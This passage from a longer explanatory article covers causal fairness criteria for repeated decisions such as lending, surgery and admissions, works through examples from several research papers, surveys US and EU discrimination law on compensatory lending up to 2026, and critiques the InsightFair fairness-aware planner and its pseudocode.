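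The results don't match the table neatly. In a fair version of Lending, a tenth of z0 started one credit band lower than the corresponding tenth of z1. The score gap grew under a program that had to use the same threshold for both groups, partly by chance. A program designed to equalize scores narrowed the gap but used different thresholds throughout. In an unfair version of Allocation, a program designed to equalize states narrowed the well-being gap but left the better-off site worse off.

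### Is unequal treatment necessary in an unfair environment?

Deng and colleagues say that when the environment violates dynamics fairness, equal long-run well-being requires treating the groups differently. This is true in the toy example's unfair environment because group z0 loses its point whatever the bank does. Two groups that start level and get the same credit will therefore end up a point apart.

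It isn't true in general. Suppose half of each group is in the high state, which is worth 1, and the groups differ only in their gain from a loan, 2.5 for z1 and 2 for z0. If the bank lends to 60% of each group, z1's average reward is 2.0 and z0's is 1.7. If it lends to nobody, both averages are 0.5. Treatment and returns are then equal, but both groups are much worse off, and the environment still violates dynamics fairness because a loan would still be worth less to z0. Raising z0's lending rate to 75% would also close the gap, without lending less to z1.

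So the claim needs another premise, such as that the bank won't close the gap by making both groups poorer. Even then, there are exceptions. If z0 starts at level 4 in the toy example, equal treatment produces equal returns. Direct effects that favour z0 in some states and z1 in others can cancel out. The bank might also be able to offer a different product that is worth the same to both groups, perhaps a loan with a fixed-price supplier.

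Compensation may also be impossible. If the bank already lends to everyone in z1, their average reward is 3.0, but lending to everyone in z0 raises theirs only to 2.5. To equalise returns, the bank would then also have to cut z1's lending rate to 80%. Extra loans can also do harm, because in the population from the first section, any loans beyond the first 50 per 100 people in z0 go to borrowers who are more likely to default than repay. When the environment is unfair, the bank should expect equal treatment to leave a gap, but more lending may not be the right remedy.

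### Closing a gap without using group membership

Some lenders can't or don't want to consider group membership. *Long-Term Fair Decision Making through Deep Generative Models* (Hu, Wu and Zhang, 2024) explains how this conflicts with long-term fairness. It defines long-term disparity as the effect of membership on people's features, such as their credit scores, at some future step. Part of this effect passes through the lender's decisions, and part bypasses them. A new lending policy can change only the first part, so it can remove the whole effect only by making the first part cancel the second. A lender that ignores membership loses the most direct way of doing this.

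Suppose z0's average score falls by 10 points a year relative to z1's for reasons unrelated to the bank, and each loan adds 30 points. To stop the gap from growing, the bank has to make about 33 more loans per 100 people in z0 than in z1. It can do so without considering membership if it lends more to people with lower scores. Say the lending rate rises by one percentage point for every three points of score that an applicant lacks. The gap will then settle at 100 points, where z0 gets the 33 extra loans because of its lower scores. If the rule is twice as steep, the gap will settle at 50. No rule of this kind brings it to zero, because z0 gets extra loans only while it is behind. (Most banks do the opposite and lend more to people with higher scores.)

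If the 10-point drift stops, the same rule shrinks the gap by a tenth every year. A rule that ignores membership can therefore repair an inherited gap in a fair environment, at least when need-based lending does some good. The conflict is harder to avoid in an unfair environment, which Hu and colleagues study. In their main example, membership directly affects people's features at every step.

They also give a reason to aim for equal states. When the groups' states are close, a lender that treats people with the same score alike will also come close to demographic parity. They measure the gap between the groups with the 1-Wasserstein distance, which for credit scores is the average number of points people in one group would have to move to reproduce the other group's distribution. If the distance is 20 points, and one point of score never changes the chance of a loan by more than 0.2 percentage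 points, then any rule that ignores group membership will produce approval rates at most 4 percentage points apart.

Hu and colleagues looked for a compromise by training a lender to keep three things small: the distance between the groups at the final step, the prediction errors, and the direct effect of group membership on each decision. They tested it on two simulated datasets of 10,000 people over ten steps, one of which started from real credit data from Taiwan. Both kinds of unfairness ended up small, with some loss of accuracy. Lenders held to demographic parity or equal opportunity were more accurate but did not clearly reduce either kind of unfairness. Because the researchers wrote the rules for how borrowers change, the results are evidence that a compromise can work, but not that it usually will. They acknowledge that changing the lender's decisions may not always be enough.

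### Changing the environment instead

If decisions can't close the gap, or can close it only through unequal treatment, another option is to change the environment. Hu and colleagues mention expanded outreach and plans that admit a top percentage of students as worth investigating, but they study only what a decision-making model can achieve. Deng and colleagues also take the environment as given.

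The earlier split of the invented bank's 0.92 gap gives a rough estimate of what such a reform would achieve. If nothing else changed, a regulator who made loans equally valuable to both groups would close 0.22 of the gap, almost as much as the 0.24 the bank would close by giving z0 the lending policy of z1.

Reforming the environment also removes the cause of the disparity. Suppose z0 loses a point of reward in the toy example because shops overcharge its members. If the bank compensates them with extra credit, they spend it on the higher prices, and the shops keep the profit. Compensation can also continue after it is no longer needed. If the overcharging stops after z0 has reached level 4, z0's yearly reward will be 5 and z1's will be 4. A bank with a compensatory policy should therefore keep testing whether the environment still disadvantages z0.

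### Whether a direct effect is an injustice

So far, "unfair" has meant only that membership directly affects the reward or the next state. A loan might be worth less to z0 because suppliers overcharge its members, which is discrimination. A drug might work less well in one sex than the other for purely biological reasons. The formula for the natural direct effect does not distinguish between these two cases.

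The difference matters when there isn't enough for everyone. In the last example, a loan is worth 2.5 to z1 and 2 to z0. Suppose the bank has money for 135 loans and each group has 100 people.

| The bank's aim | Loans to z1 | Loans to z0 | z1's average reward | z0's average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest total benefit | 100 | 35 | 3.00 | 1.20 |
| Equal lending rates | 67.5 | 67.5 | 2.19 | 1.85 |
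| Equal returns | 60 | 75 | 2.00 | 2.00 |

The case for the criterion in the first row is strong when the resource is a medicine and the difference in benefit is biological, but if the difference comes from overcharging, that criterion penalises people for having been overcharged.

*Causal Fairness for Outcome Control* (Plečko and Bareinboim, 2023) proposes benefit fairness as a minimum standard for decisions. This is the condition that one of Lear and Zhang's lenders had to meet. The paper defines the benefit as the expected improvement from a positive decision, given everything the decision-maker knows about the person. In the table, no one in z0 has the same benefit as anyone in z1, so the standard rules out none of the three rows.

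Their main example is an imaginary hospital that can operate on half of its cancer patients. Surgery raises a patient's chance of surviving for two years by a third of their severity score, which runs from 0 to 1. The formula is the same for men and women, but women have regular screening, so doctors catch their cancers earlier and they are less ill on average. If the hospital operates on everyone with a score above 0.5, it satisfies benefit fairness and saves as many lives as possible, but it operates on 75% of the men and 25% of the women.

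The clinicians in the example decide that this difference is unfair. They estimate how much each woman would benefit if women were as ill as men, and choose patients by the adjusted benefit, which equalises the rates. Alternatively, they can keep the actual benefits and use different cutoffs for men and women to limit the difference in rates, for instance to 20 percentage points. For the same rates, the two methods choose the same patients, provided that the adjustment doesn't change the order of patients within each sex. The example's equations imply these results:

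| Rule | Men who have surgery | Women who have surgery | Lives saved per 1,000 patients | Men's survival | Women's survival |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benefit fairness | 75% | 25% | 125 | 56% | 49% |
| Difference of 20 points | 60% | 40% | 122 | 53% | 51% |
| Equal rates | 50% | 50% | 116 | 51% | 52% |

Equal surgery rates lead to nine more deaths per 1,000 patients, but they also nearly equalise survival. This is partly because the equations, oddly, make patients who have surgery more likely to survive the more ill they were beforehand. It isn't obvious that an early diagnosis should entitle anyone to more surgery, and the hospital might do better to offer men screening.

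Plečko and Bareinboim also analysed mechanical ventilation among 50,827 intensive care patients in Boston. Men were 2.2 percentage points more likely to receive it, and 1.6 of those points were a direct effect of sex. At every level of estimated benefit, women were less likely than men to be ventilated. A policy that ventilated the same number of patients but satisfied benefit fairness would reduce the difference to 0.9 points. The remaining difference arose mostly because the men were more severely ill.

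Even among otherwise similar patients, men seemed to benefit more from ventilation. When the researchers removed this direct effect from the estimated benefits, the difference in treatment fell to 0.7 points. Whether a hospital should do the same depends on why men seem to benefit more. If the reason is physiological, the adjustment takes ventilators away from patients who would gain more from them. If staff ventilate women less skilfully, improving the care would be better. A hidden difference between male and female patients could also explain the result, in which case there may be nothing to correct.

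### Which routes the decision-maker may use

The same problem arises with indirect effects. Fewer members of z0 are in the high state, so a bank that considers the state will lend to z0 less often. Whether this is acceptable depends on business necessity, the idea in US discrimination law that a business may sometimes use information that disadvantages one group if that information is relevant enough to the job or the business.

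*Reconciling Predictive and Statistical Parity* (Plečko and Bareinboim, 2023) turns this into a test for predictions. Someone first decides which causal routes from membership to the prediction are legitimate, usually on the basis of law and social consensus. Membership must have no effect on the prediction along any other route. Along a legitimate route, its effect on the prediction must equal its effect on the actual outcome. For example, if z0's lower scores reduce its repayment rate by 5 percentage points and the bank may use scores, then the scores must also lower z0's predicted repayment rate by 5 points.

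This puts demographic parity and predictive parity at opposite ends of one scale. If no route is legitimate, the aim is demographic parity, which requires predictions to be unrelated to group membership. If every route is legitimate, the aim is predictive parity, which requires people with the same prediction to have the same chance of the outcome in every group. Most real disputes are about positions in between, where some routes are legitimate and others are not.

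Plečko and Bareinboim apply the test to the Broward County data on reoffending. They suppose that a court allows predictions to reflect differences in age and gender between racial groups, but not differences in previous offences or current charges. The commercial risk score fails because race affects it both directly and through offences and charges. The route through offences and charges accounts for 5.1 percentage points of the racial difference in actual reoffending but 7.7 points of the difference in predictions, so the score would probably fail even if the court allowed that route. However, the test relies on recorded reoffending, so if the police are more likely to catch reoffenders from one group, a prediction can pass by reproducing that bias.

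*Fairness-Accuracy Trade-Offs* (Plečko and Bareinboim, 2024) argues that removing the effect of group membership along a causal route almost always makes predictions less accurate. In its simplest example, removing a direct effect of size α narrows the gap between groups by α and increases the mean squared error by α²/2. Removing a small direct effect therefore adds little error, 0.02 for an effect of 0.2 compared with 0.5 for an effect of 1. A decision-maker can use such figures to compare routes. However, they measure accuracy against the recorded outcome, so if the records are biased, some of the measured loss in accuracy comes only from no longer reproducing that bias.

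### Who should repair an inherited gap

Even if the bank is allowed to base its decisions on unequal states, it might still have a duty to repair them. Each fairness criterion assumes a position on that duty. Under equal decisions, the bank is responsible only for the disparity it adds, while equal states and equal returns also require it to repair gaps that others caused.

One argument for the narrower view is that a bank with the same rule for everyone didn't make z0 poorer, and neither did the customers who may have to pay for the repair. It is also unclear how much each institution would owe. If z0's average income is 20% behind, and a bank, an employer and a college each do enough to close the whole gap, z0 may end up far ahead. Hu and colleagues also mention two criticisms of affirmative action, that it may discriminate against other groups and that it may stigmatise the people it is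 meant to help as unqualified.

On the other hand, institutions held responsible only for the disparity they add can sustain a gap indefinitely, as in the earlier example where the police and the prosecutor each took the other's past decisions as given. The institutions that caused the gap may no longer exist, or may be unable to fix it. A uniform lending rule can also make an inherited disadvantage worse, as the invented bank's did when it lent less to everyone in the low state.

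On either view, the bank should repair the part of an inherited gap that it added in earlier years, even if that part now appears in the applicants' scores. Otherwise the bank could escape responsibility for any unfair refusal by waiting a year. The disagreement about the rest of the gap is moral, and people on both sides could accept the same figures.

### Do fairness constraints leave everyone worse off?

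Nilforoshan and colleagues raise a more general objection to choosing decisions by a fairness criterion. They prove that, for almost every possible population, if a policy satisfies any of several common causal criteria, there is another feasible policy that every stakeholder in a broad class would prefer.

In their college example, places are limited. Every stakeholder wants more graduates, but each may value racial diversity to any degree or not at all. In a simulation with 100,000 applicants, each of the causal criteria led to fewer graduates and a less diverse class than the college could have had without it.

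The general proof covers three kinds of criteria:

- Counterfactual equalized odds requires equal admission rates across groups among applicants who would graduate if admitted, and also among those who wouldn't.
- Conditional principal fairness requires equal rates among applicants who would have the same outcome as each other if admitted and the same outcome if rejected. It may also require them to be similar in other ways.
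- Path-specific fairness requires that a change of race along certain causal routes would not change the chance of admission. If it covers every route, it can amount to counterfactual fairness.

Nilforoshan and colleagues also discuss counterfactual predictive parity, under which rejected applicants from each group would have graduated at the same rate. The general proof doesn't cover this criterion, but they show it has the same problem in some common cases, including the college example.

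The reason is easiest to see for equalized odds. Any policy that the stakeholders wouldn't unanimously reject sets a cutoff for each group and admits the applicants above it. With two groups, the number of places and the requirement of equal admission rates among applicants who would graduate together determine both cutoffs. Equalized odds also requires equal rates among applicants who wouldn't graduate, and with no cutoff left to adjust, those rates match only by coincidence.

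Counterfactual fairness can be even more restrictive and force the college to admit people by lottery. Suppose the applicant with the best chance of admission has a chance of 0.9. If she had belonged to the other group, she might have had any of the possible test scores, and her 0.9 has to equal the average chance of admission over those scores. Since nobody's chance is above 0.9, the average can be 0.9 only if everyone in the other group has a chance of 0.9. The same reasoning then applies to her own group, so everyone has the same chance. If the college also considers age, which race doesn't affect, it may admit people by age but still not by test score. The argument doesn't work if changing race would shift every score by the same number of points, because the college could then use two cutoffs that far apart. Nilforoshan and colleagues think such uniform effects are rare.

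The criteria in the proof include neither equal returns nor equal states. The argument about cutoffs doesn't carry over to equal returns, because equal returns imposes only one condition and leaves the bank one cutoff to adjust. The proof also covers only a single round of decisions, so it doesn't establish what happens when admissions in one round change the applicants in the next.

The class of stakeholders is broad, but its members have to agree on how to rank applicants from the same group. Some professors may want the students who are most likely to graduate, while others want those whom admission would help most, and there may be no alternative that both prefer. The class also excludes anyone who cares about how the college chooses students as well as which students it admits. Someone who thinks race should never affect a person's chances, even indirectly, might prefer the lottery despite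 its results.

*Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations* (2024) offers a partial answer. It describes counterfactual fairness as a way to filter the information that goes into a prediction. Designers can then make the best use of what remains and add other constraints, since the filter is not meant to produce an efficient allocation by itself. This is a fair point about predictions, but if the college applies the requirement to the admission decisions themselves and almost no information passes the filter, it can still do no better than a lottery.

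*Fair Policy Targeting* (2020) reverses the order. A policymaker first rules out every policy that could be improved for one group without harming another, then chooses the least unfair of those that remain. In the example with 135 loans, this rules out making no loans, because any loan would help someone. Any division that uses all 135 loans remains, and if unfairness is measured by the gap in returns, the bank will make 60 loans to z1 and 75 to z0. If the bank has enough money for 200 loans, the only policy left is lending to everyone. The average reward is then 3.0 in z1 and 2.5 in z0, a gap the bank has to accept.

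## What discrimination law allows

A bank in an unfair environment might want a compensatory policy that favours people because they belong to z0. Discrimination law in the United States and the European Union also protects members of z1, so a policy that closes the gap in returns may be illegal.

### Disparate treatment and disparate impact

American law recognises two main kinds of discrimination. Disparate treatment means treating someone worse because of race, sex or another protected characteristic, as when a bank lends to z1 applicants with a score of 640 but refuses z0 applicants with the same score. Disparate impact means applying a neutral-looking rule that harms one group more, without a good enough reason. The Supreme Court first recognised disparate impact in *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), where the company required a diploma and test scores for its better jobs. These requirements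 excluded many Black workers, and the company hadn't shown that either one measured the ability to do the work.

Plečko and Bareinboim connect disparate treatment with the direct effect of group membership, and disparate impact with the indirect and spurious effects. One legal test for disparate treatment is whether a similarly situated person outside the protected group would have suffered the same fate. The comparison resembles a direct effect because only group membership changes. For disparate impact, an analyst would set aside the causal paths that business necessity permits and count the rest as discrimination. In the Berkeley example, the university couldn't consider an applicant's sex, but it might be able to defend a gap that arises from applicants' choice of department.

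### Where the mapping fails

The mapping works best when the outcome is a single decision, because a direct effect on a decision is something the decision-maker did. In a sequence of decisions, the outcome is usually the reward or the return, and a direct effect on either does not pass through the decision-maker's choices. In the biased toy environment, if the bank gives both groups one unit of credit, z0 still gets a point less because the shops charge its members more. An analyst could correctly report "a direct effect of race on borrowers' returns", and a lawyer who relied on the mapping would wrongly blame the bank for the shops' higher prices.

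| Route from membership | What happens | Closest legal category |
|---|---|---|
| Straight to the decision | The bank uses membership | Disparate treatment by the bank |
| Through the score to the decision | The bank uses scores that differ between groups | Disparate impact, unless the bank can justify using scores |
| Straight to the reward or next state | Shops, employers or biology affect the groups differently | Usually nothing the bank did; perhaps discrimination by someone else |
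| Through last year's decision and this year's score | An old refusal lowers a new score | Disparate treatment last year, which looks like disparate impact this year |

The mapping also fails for compensation. If a bank gives group z0 extra credit to equalise returns, group membership directly affects its decisions, so the policy that removes the well-being gap is also the clearest case of disparate treatment.

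American courts separate the bank from its environment to some extent. In *Texas Department of Housing v. Inclusive Communities* (2015), the Supreme Court required plaintiffs to show that the defendant's policy caused the disparity, so that defendants aren't liable for disparities they didn't create. But a lender can be part of the cause even when someone else sets the price. In 2013 the car lender Ally agreed to pay $98 million after federal agencies alleged that it let dealers mark up interest rates, and that Black, Hispanic and Asian borrowers paid more as a result. An analyst who treated the dealers as part of the environment would have missed the lender's policy of allowing markups.

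The legal and causal categories also differ over intent. A bank that uses postcodes to exclude group z0 commits disparate treatment, even though the path through postcode is indirect in the causal diagram.

### Group-specific decisions in the United States

Since 1976, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act has prohibited lenders from discriminating by race, colour, religion, national origin, sex, marital status or age in any aspect of a credit transaction. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau implements the Act through rules called Regulation B. The official commentary on Regulation B allows a statistical credit-scoring system to use age in limited ways, but no other protected characteristic. A lender therefore can't include race or sex in its scoring model, even to help the disadvantaged group.

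The main exception used to be the special purpose credit programme, which serves people who have trouble getting ordinary credit. Until July 2026, a bank could reserve such a programme for a racial group or for women if they probably wouldn't otherwise get the credit, or would get it on worse terms. The CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), a final rule published on 22 April, bans the use of race, colour, national origin or sex to decide eligibility for any such programme that a for-profit lender offers or joins.

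Such programmes may still use other protected characteristics, such as age or religion, but the lender needs evidence that each participant would otherwise be denied credit because of that characteristic. The test for an unfair environment can't provide this evidence because it estimates an average over a group, not the reason for one person's refusal. It may also show that loans are worth less to z0 even if the bank never refuses anyone.

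In August 2026, seven federal agencies, including the CFPB and the Department of Justice, withdrew a 2022 statement that had encouraged these programmes. Their notice, the *Interagency Rescission of the Interagency Statement on Special Purpose Credit Programs* (2026), rejects "generalized remedial 'equity' initiatives" where there are no specific cases of unlawful discrimination. It leaves open whether discrimination by somebody else, such as the overcharging shops, would count. Some banks had already closed their programmes, as Place (2026) reported in *Banks ended aid to minority borrowers before official ban*.

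The new ban doesn't cover programmes that nonprofit organisations run without a for-profit partner. But Section 1981, a civil rights law, prohibits racial discrimination in contracts no matter who makes them. In 2024, a federal appeals court relied on it to block a grant contest open only to businesses owned by Black women.

Employers face similar limits. A 1991 amendment to Title VII, the main federal law on employment discrimination, bars them from adjusting test scores or using different cutoffs by race or sex. New Haven discarded the results of a promotion exam because too few Black firefighters would have been promoted. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court ruled that this was disparate treatment, because the city had no strong evidence that using the results would make it liable for disparate impact. An employer whose audit finds only an unfair environment would struggle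 to produce such evidence, because the finding is about what others did. In 1979 and 1987, the Court had allowed some voluntary plans to correct imbalances in traditionally segregated jobs. Its 2023 decision against race-conscious college admissions has put in dispute how much of that permission remains.

### The retreat from disparate impact

Executive Order 14281, which President Trump signed on 23 April 2025, aims to eliminate disparate-impact liability "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible". It directs federal agencies to give disparate-impact cases low priority. It also directs the attorney general to consider whether federal authority overrides state laws that impose such liability, according to the National Association of Realtors' *Executive Order Targets Disparate Impact Liability*.

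The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025) argues that disparate-impact liability pushes organisations to rebalance outcomes by race, which is itself unequal treatment. *Ricci* is an example of this tension. But a company can also avoid liability by dropping a requirement that serves no purpose, as Duke Power could have done, and this treats nobody differently because of race.

An executive order can't repeal a statute. Congress wrote disparate impact into Title VII in 1991, and the Supreme Court confirmed in *Inclusive Communities* that it applies under the Fair Housing Act. So workers and home buyers can still sue, but with less help from the government. *Trump's Executive Order*, a critique by the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, a coalition of civil rights groups, describes pressure on agencies to drop pending cases and ask courts to lift existing orders.

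The law is less certain for other kinds of credit. Regulation B had recognised disparate impact, under the name "effects test", since 1977. The April 2026 rule removed the test and added a statement that the Act does not provide for it. The CFPB relies mainly on the wording of the Act, which prohibits discrimination "on the basis of" race but has no phrase about effects like the Fair Housing Act's "otherwise make unavailable".

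There are two good arguments against this reading. First, a 1976 Senate report said courts and agencies could consider the effects of a lender's practices, and named *Griggs* as a guide. Second, the Fair Housing Act's section on home loans has no phrase about effects either, yet the Supreme Court held that it covers disparate impact. The CFPB replies that the Court barely explained that holding and based it on an earlier case, in which a closely connected clause did mention effects. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act has no such clause.

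The Supreme Court hasn't decided the question for this Act, and since a 2024 ruling courts no longer defer to an agency's reading of an ambiguous statute. The National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers sued on 29 October 2026 to overturn the changes, according to their lawyers' press release, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026). It was the second suit against the rule, according to Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules*. For now, a lender whose unnecessary requirement shuts out more of z0 risks a disparate-impact claim over its mortgages, but may have a defence for its car loans. State law may still cover both kinds of loan.

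The new commentary also treats a neutral criterion as discrimination if the lender designed or applied it as a proxy, intending to help or harm people because of a protected characteristic. This could apply to the previous section's need-based rule, under which a bank lends more to people with low scores. Suppose a bank tries ten versions and adopts the one that most reduces the racial gap. The rule never uses race, but the bank's files would show why it chose that version. A mortgage lender looking for a less harmful rule to comply with the Fair Housing Act would create the same kind of record. It is unclear how courts will treat such records.

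Measuring the gap is easier to defend than acting on it. Regulation B lets lenders collect otherwise restricted data for a self-test of their own compliance, but that permission may not cover a study of the environment. Outside researchers will have less data because, according to the CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002*, a separate rule from May 2026 removed prices and reasons for refusal from what lenders must report on small-business loans. Without prices, researchers cannot use those reports to check whether z0's businesses pay more for the same loan.

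### The European Union

EU law draws a similar distinction between direct and indirect discrimination. The Race Equality Directive of 2000 covers ethnic origin in access to services, including loans, and a 2004 directive does the same for sex. Direct discrimination means treating someone less favourably, on one of these grounds, than another person in a comparable situation. It doesn't require intent, and with few exceptions a lender can't justify it. Indirect discrimination means putting a group at a particular disadvantage through a neutral practice, unless the practice is an appropriate and necessary way to reach a legitimate aim.

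The Court of Justice of the EU considers more than the variables in a rule. In the *CHEZ* case (2015), a Bulgarian electricity company hung its meters about six metres up in a mainly Roma district, but within easy reach elsewhere. The Court said this would be direct discrimination if the company did it because of the residents' ethnic origin. If not, it could still be indirect discrimination. A causal diagram would show an indirect route through the district either way.

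The directives allow member states to adopt positive action, meaning measures to prevent or compensate for disadvantages linked to ethnic origin or sex, so a bank needs support in its national law. The Court has set limits on positive action in cases about hiring. In *Kalanke* (1995), it rejected automatic priority for women over equally qualified men. In *Marschall* (1997), it accepted priority that allowed exceptions based on an individual man's circumstances, and in *Abrahamsson* (2000), it rejected choosing a less qualified woman. Applying these rulings to loans and ethnic origin takes some guesswork, but a fixed lower cutoff for z0 looks more like the schemes the Court rejected.

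The 2023 Consumer Credit Directive, which member states have had to apply since 20 November 2026, also bars consumer lenders from using ethnic origin, religion, health or other specially protected data to assess creditworthiness. Sex isn't in that category, but the 2004 directive still applies to it.

The AI Act classes most systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk. As adopted in 2024, it makes an exception that lets providers of these systems process specially protected data, but only where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias and other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would be inadequate. The provider must restrict access to the data, not pass it on, and delete it once the bias is corrected. The Act also requires checks for bias "especially where data outputs influence inputs for future operations", a description that fits repeated lending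 well.

This exception covers measuring and correcting the system, but it doesn't authorise lending by ethnic origin. It applies to the provider of a system, so a bank that buys its model from another company may not be covered. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed extending the exception to companies that use AI systems and postponing the rules for high-risk systems. A bank that wants to rely on the exception should check the amended text to see who is covered and when the rules apply.

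### Preserving or correcting existing inequality

In *Bias Preservation in Machine Learning*, Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell (2021) ask which fairness criteria suit the aims of EU law. They call a criterion bias-preserving if it allows the inequality already in the data to continue, and bias-transforming if it doesn't. A model that predicts the recorded outcomes perfectly will satisfy any bias-preserving criterion.

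Suppose 80 of every 100 people in z1 would repay a loan, compared with 60 of every 100 in z0, and that the z0 figure would be 70 if shops didn't overcharge that group. A model that predicts repayment perfectly approves 80 people in z1 and 60 in z0. This satisfies equal opportunity because everyone who would repay gets a loan, even though ten people in z0 are denied one because of the overcharging. The 20-point difference in approval rates violates demographic parity, but that criterion doesn't separate the half caused by overcharging from the rest.

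Wachter and colleagues argue that EU law aims to level the playing field as well as to stop new discrimination, so they recommend bias-transforming criteria. A lender who uses other criteria may have to justify the disparity they leave, though Wachter and colleagues don't claim that those criteria are illegal.

Hilde Weerts and colleagues (2023) are more cautious about turning law into metrics. *Algorithmic Unfairness through the Lens of EU Non-Discrimination Law: Or Why the Law is not a Decision Tree* compares fairness criteria with the Court's reasoning and finds that both often leave their moral assumptions unstated. A lender can't establish compliance by picking the right criterion. The recommendation of Wachter and colleagues also has a practical problem. Equal returns would count as bias-transforming, but in an unfair environment a bank often needs group-specific decisions to achieve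 them, and those are direct discrimination unless positive action covers them. Using such a criterion to find a problem is therefore safer for the bank than using it to set lending policy.

### One lender's options

Suppose the bank in the earlier example finds that members of group z0 benefit less from loans because suppliers overcharge them. The groups are ethnic, the bank is a for-profit consumer lender, and it already treats people with the same score alike.

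| Remedy | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| A lower cutoff or cheaper loans for z0 | Illegal as disparate treatment | Direct discrimination unless national law permits it as positive action; ethnic data barred from credit assessment |
| A separate programme reserved for z0 | Closed to for-profit lenders | Possible only as proportionate positive action under national law |
| More lending to low-score applicants from both groups | No use of race, but risky if the bank chose the rule to favour z0 | Generally open, if the bank can justify any group disadvantage it creates |
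| Advertising aimed at z0 | Open under Regulation B | Usually open |
| A loan with a fixed-price supplier, offered to everyone | Open | Open |
| Complaints about the suppliers to the authorities | Open | Open |

The fixed-price loan looks best in both places, because it avoids the overcharging without any group-specific decisions. Advertising to z0 is easier to defend in the US than it was, because the CFPB now says that encouraging one group to apply doesn't discourage the others. But advertising would only bring z0's members more of the loans that are worth less to them.

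The answer changes if the bank chose the suppliers. If borrowers can spend the loan only at its partner shops, the overcharging partly results from the bank's own policy. In the EU, this could be indirect discrimination, and the bank would have to justify the arrangement or change it. In the US, it resembles the Ally case, but the CFPB no longer accepts the theory behind that case. A borrower would therefore have to show intent, rely on state law, or persuade a court that the Act still covers disparate impact.

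The pending American lawsuits could reopen some of these options. The provisions of the April 2026 rule are severable, so a court could restore either special purpose programmes or the effects test without the other. Neither result would let the bank use a lower cutoff for z0 in its ordinary lending.

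## Learning a policy that meets the criterion

A bank that has chosen a criterion and checked the law still has to find a lending policy that satisfies both. In the toy example, trying a few amounts of credit was enough. A real bank has to account for many possible scores and decisions over many years, and it knows the environment only from its records, so researchers use reinforcement learning.

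### How InsightFair plans

Deng and colleagues designed a program called InsightFair to pursue equal returns while treating the groups alike where possible. It learns a model of the environment and uses the model to try out decisions before making them:

1. Collect records, at first by making random decisions.
2. Train several models to predict the reward and the next state from the current state, the decision and group membership. Where the models disagree, their predictions are uncertain.
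3. Use the models and the records to test for dynamics fairness.
4. Compare the groups' current states. If the environment is fair and the states are close enough, draw random plans, several steps long, that give both groups the same decisions. Otherwise, draw separate plans for each group.
5. Predict the results of each plan, and score it by its return minus λ times the predicted well-being gap. The weight λ sets how much return the program will give up to narrow the gap.
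6. Keep the plans with the best scores, draw new plans similar to them, and repeat a few times.
7. Carry out only the first decision of the best plan, observe the new states, and go back to step 4.
8. At the end of the episode, add the new records and go back to step 2.

Experts in the field decide how close the states must be, but the pseudocode gives no cutoff for the fairness test. Estimated effects are almost never exactly zero, so a program that followed the pseudocode literally would classify nearly every environment as unfair. A bank would need a margin of error for the test, like the one described earlier. It would probably also start from its existing records instead of random decisions, and those records may not include both groups for every combination of score and decision.

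### Two faults in the pseudocode

The pseudocode in an appendix to the preprint has two errors. One is in the flag that passes the result of the fairness test to the planner. The training code sets the flag to 0 if the environment is fair and to 1 if unfair, but the planner draws shared plans when the flag is 1. A program that followed the pseudocode would therefore give the groups the same decisions in an unfair environment, once their states were close, and plan for them separately in a fair one.

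The other fault is in the penalty, which subtracts the signed gap (z1's return minus z0's) instead of its size. A plan that leaves z1 worse off than z0 has a negative gap, so it earns a bonus. Here are two invented plans, with λ = 1:

| Plan | z1's return | z0's return | Total return | Gap | Score with the signed gap | Score with the size of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 10 | 20 | 0 | 20 | 20 |
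| B | 6 | 12 | 18 | −6 | 24 | 12 |

The signed version gives plan B the higher score, even though plan B has a lower total return and a larger gap. With λ = 1, the score is twice z0's return, so z1's return has no effect. With a larger λ, the score rises as z1's return falls. Taking the absolute value of the gap solves the problem, and so does squaring it, as Lear and Zhang do.

Deng and colleagues' published conference version describes InsightFair only in prose and leaves the details to the supplement, so it neither repeats nor corrects the faults. The prose gives the right rule for shared plans but doesn't say whether the sign of the gap matters. The experiments suggest that the researchers' own program read the flag correctly, because it gave the groups the same decisions in a fair environment. They are weaker evidence about the penalty, since a program with the faulty penalty could still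 narrow a gap without reversing it if λ were small. Anyone who uses InsightFair should check both lines in the code.

### What happened in the simulations

Deng and colleagues compared InsightFair with four other programs in their Allocation and Lending simulations. PETS, the planner that InsightFair extends, ignores fairness. Fair-A is a version of PETS that must give both groups the same decisions, and Fair-S is one that tries to equalise their states. SAC learns a policy by trial and error without building a model of the environment.

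In the unfair versions of the simulations, the two groups started in the same state, but one had a small advantage in both rewards and changes of state. In the fair versions, neither group had this advantage, but z0 started slightly behind. In Allocation, for example, z0 started with an incident rate of 6.2, compared with 6.0 for the other group.

| Simulation | InsightFair | Other programs |
|---|---|---|
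| Unfair Allocation | Return slightly below PETS and Fair-A, with a much smaller well-being gap | Fair-S also narrowed the gap, but gave up more return |
| Unfair Lending | Smallest well-being gap, with a comparable return | Fair-A did worst, because it couldn't adapt to the groups' different dynamics |
| Fair Allocation | No decision gap in most steps | PETS treated the sites differently throughout |
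| Fair Lending | No decision gap once the groups' scores were close | PETS set very different thresholds even when scores were close |

The results for unfair Allocation are averages over five runs with different random seeds. SAC performed worst in both simulations during the training period. The paper presents these results as curves and descriptions, so a reader can't calculate how much return InsightFair lost per unit reduction in the gap.

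The comparison also doesn't show whether the fairness test helps, because it omits PETS with a penalty on the gap but without the test. The test matters only in a fair environment. In an unfair one, InsightFair and PETS both plan separately for each group and differ only in the penalty, so InsightFair's success there is evidence for the penalty rather than the test.

Two simulators can show that the planner works when it can learn an accurate model and experiment freely. Their rules stay the same, the groups don't compete for anything, and no loan officer has information that is missing from the records. In Lending, the "well-being gap" is a gap in the bank's profit, not in the borrowers' welfare. An American lender couldn't legally use the separate plans, because they set thresholds by group.

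### Deciding as if the group had been different

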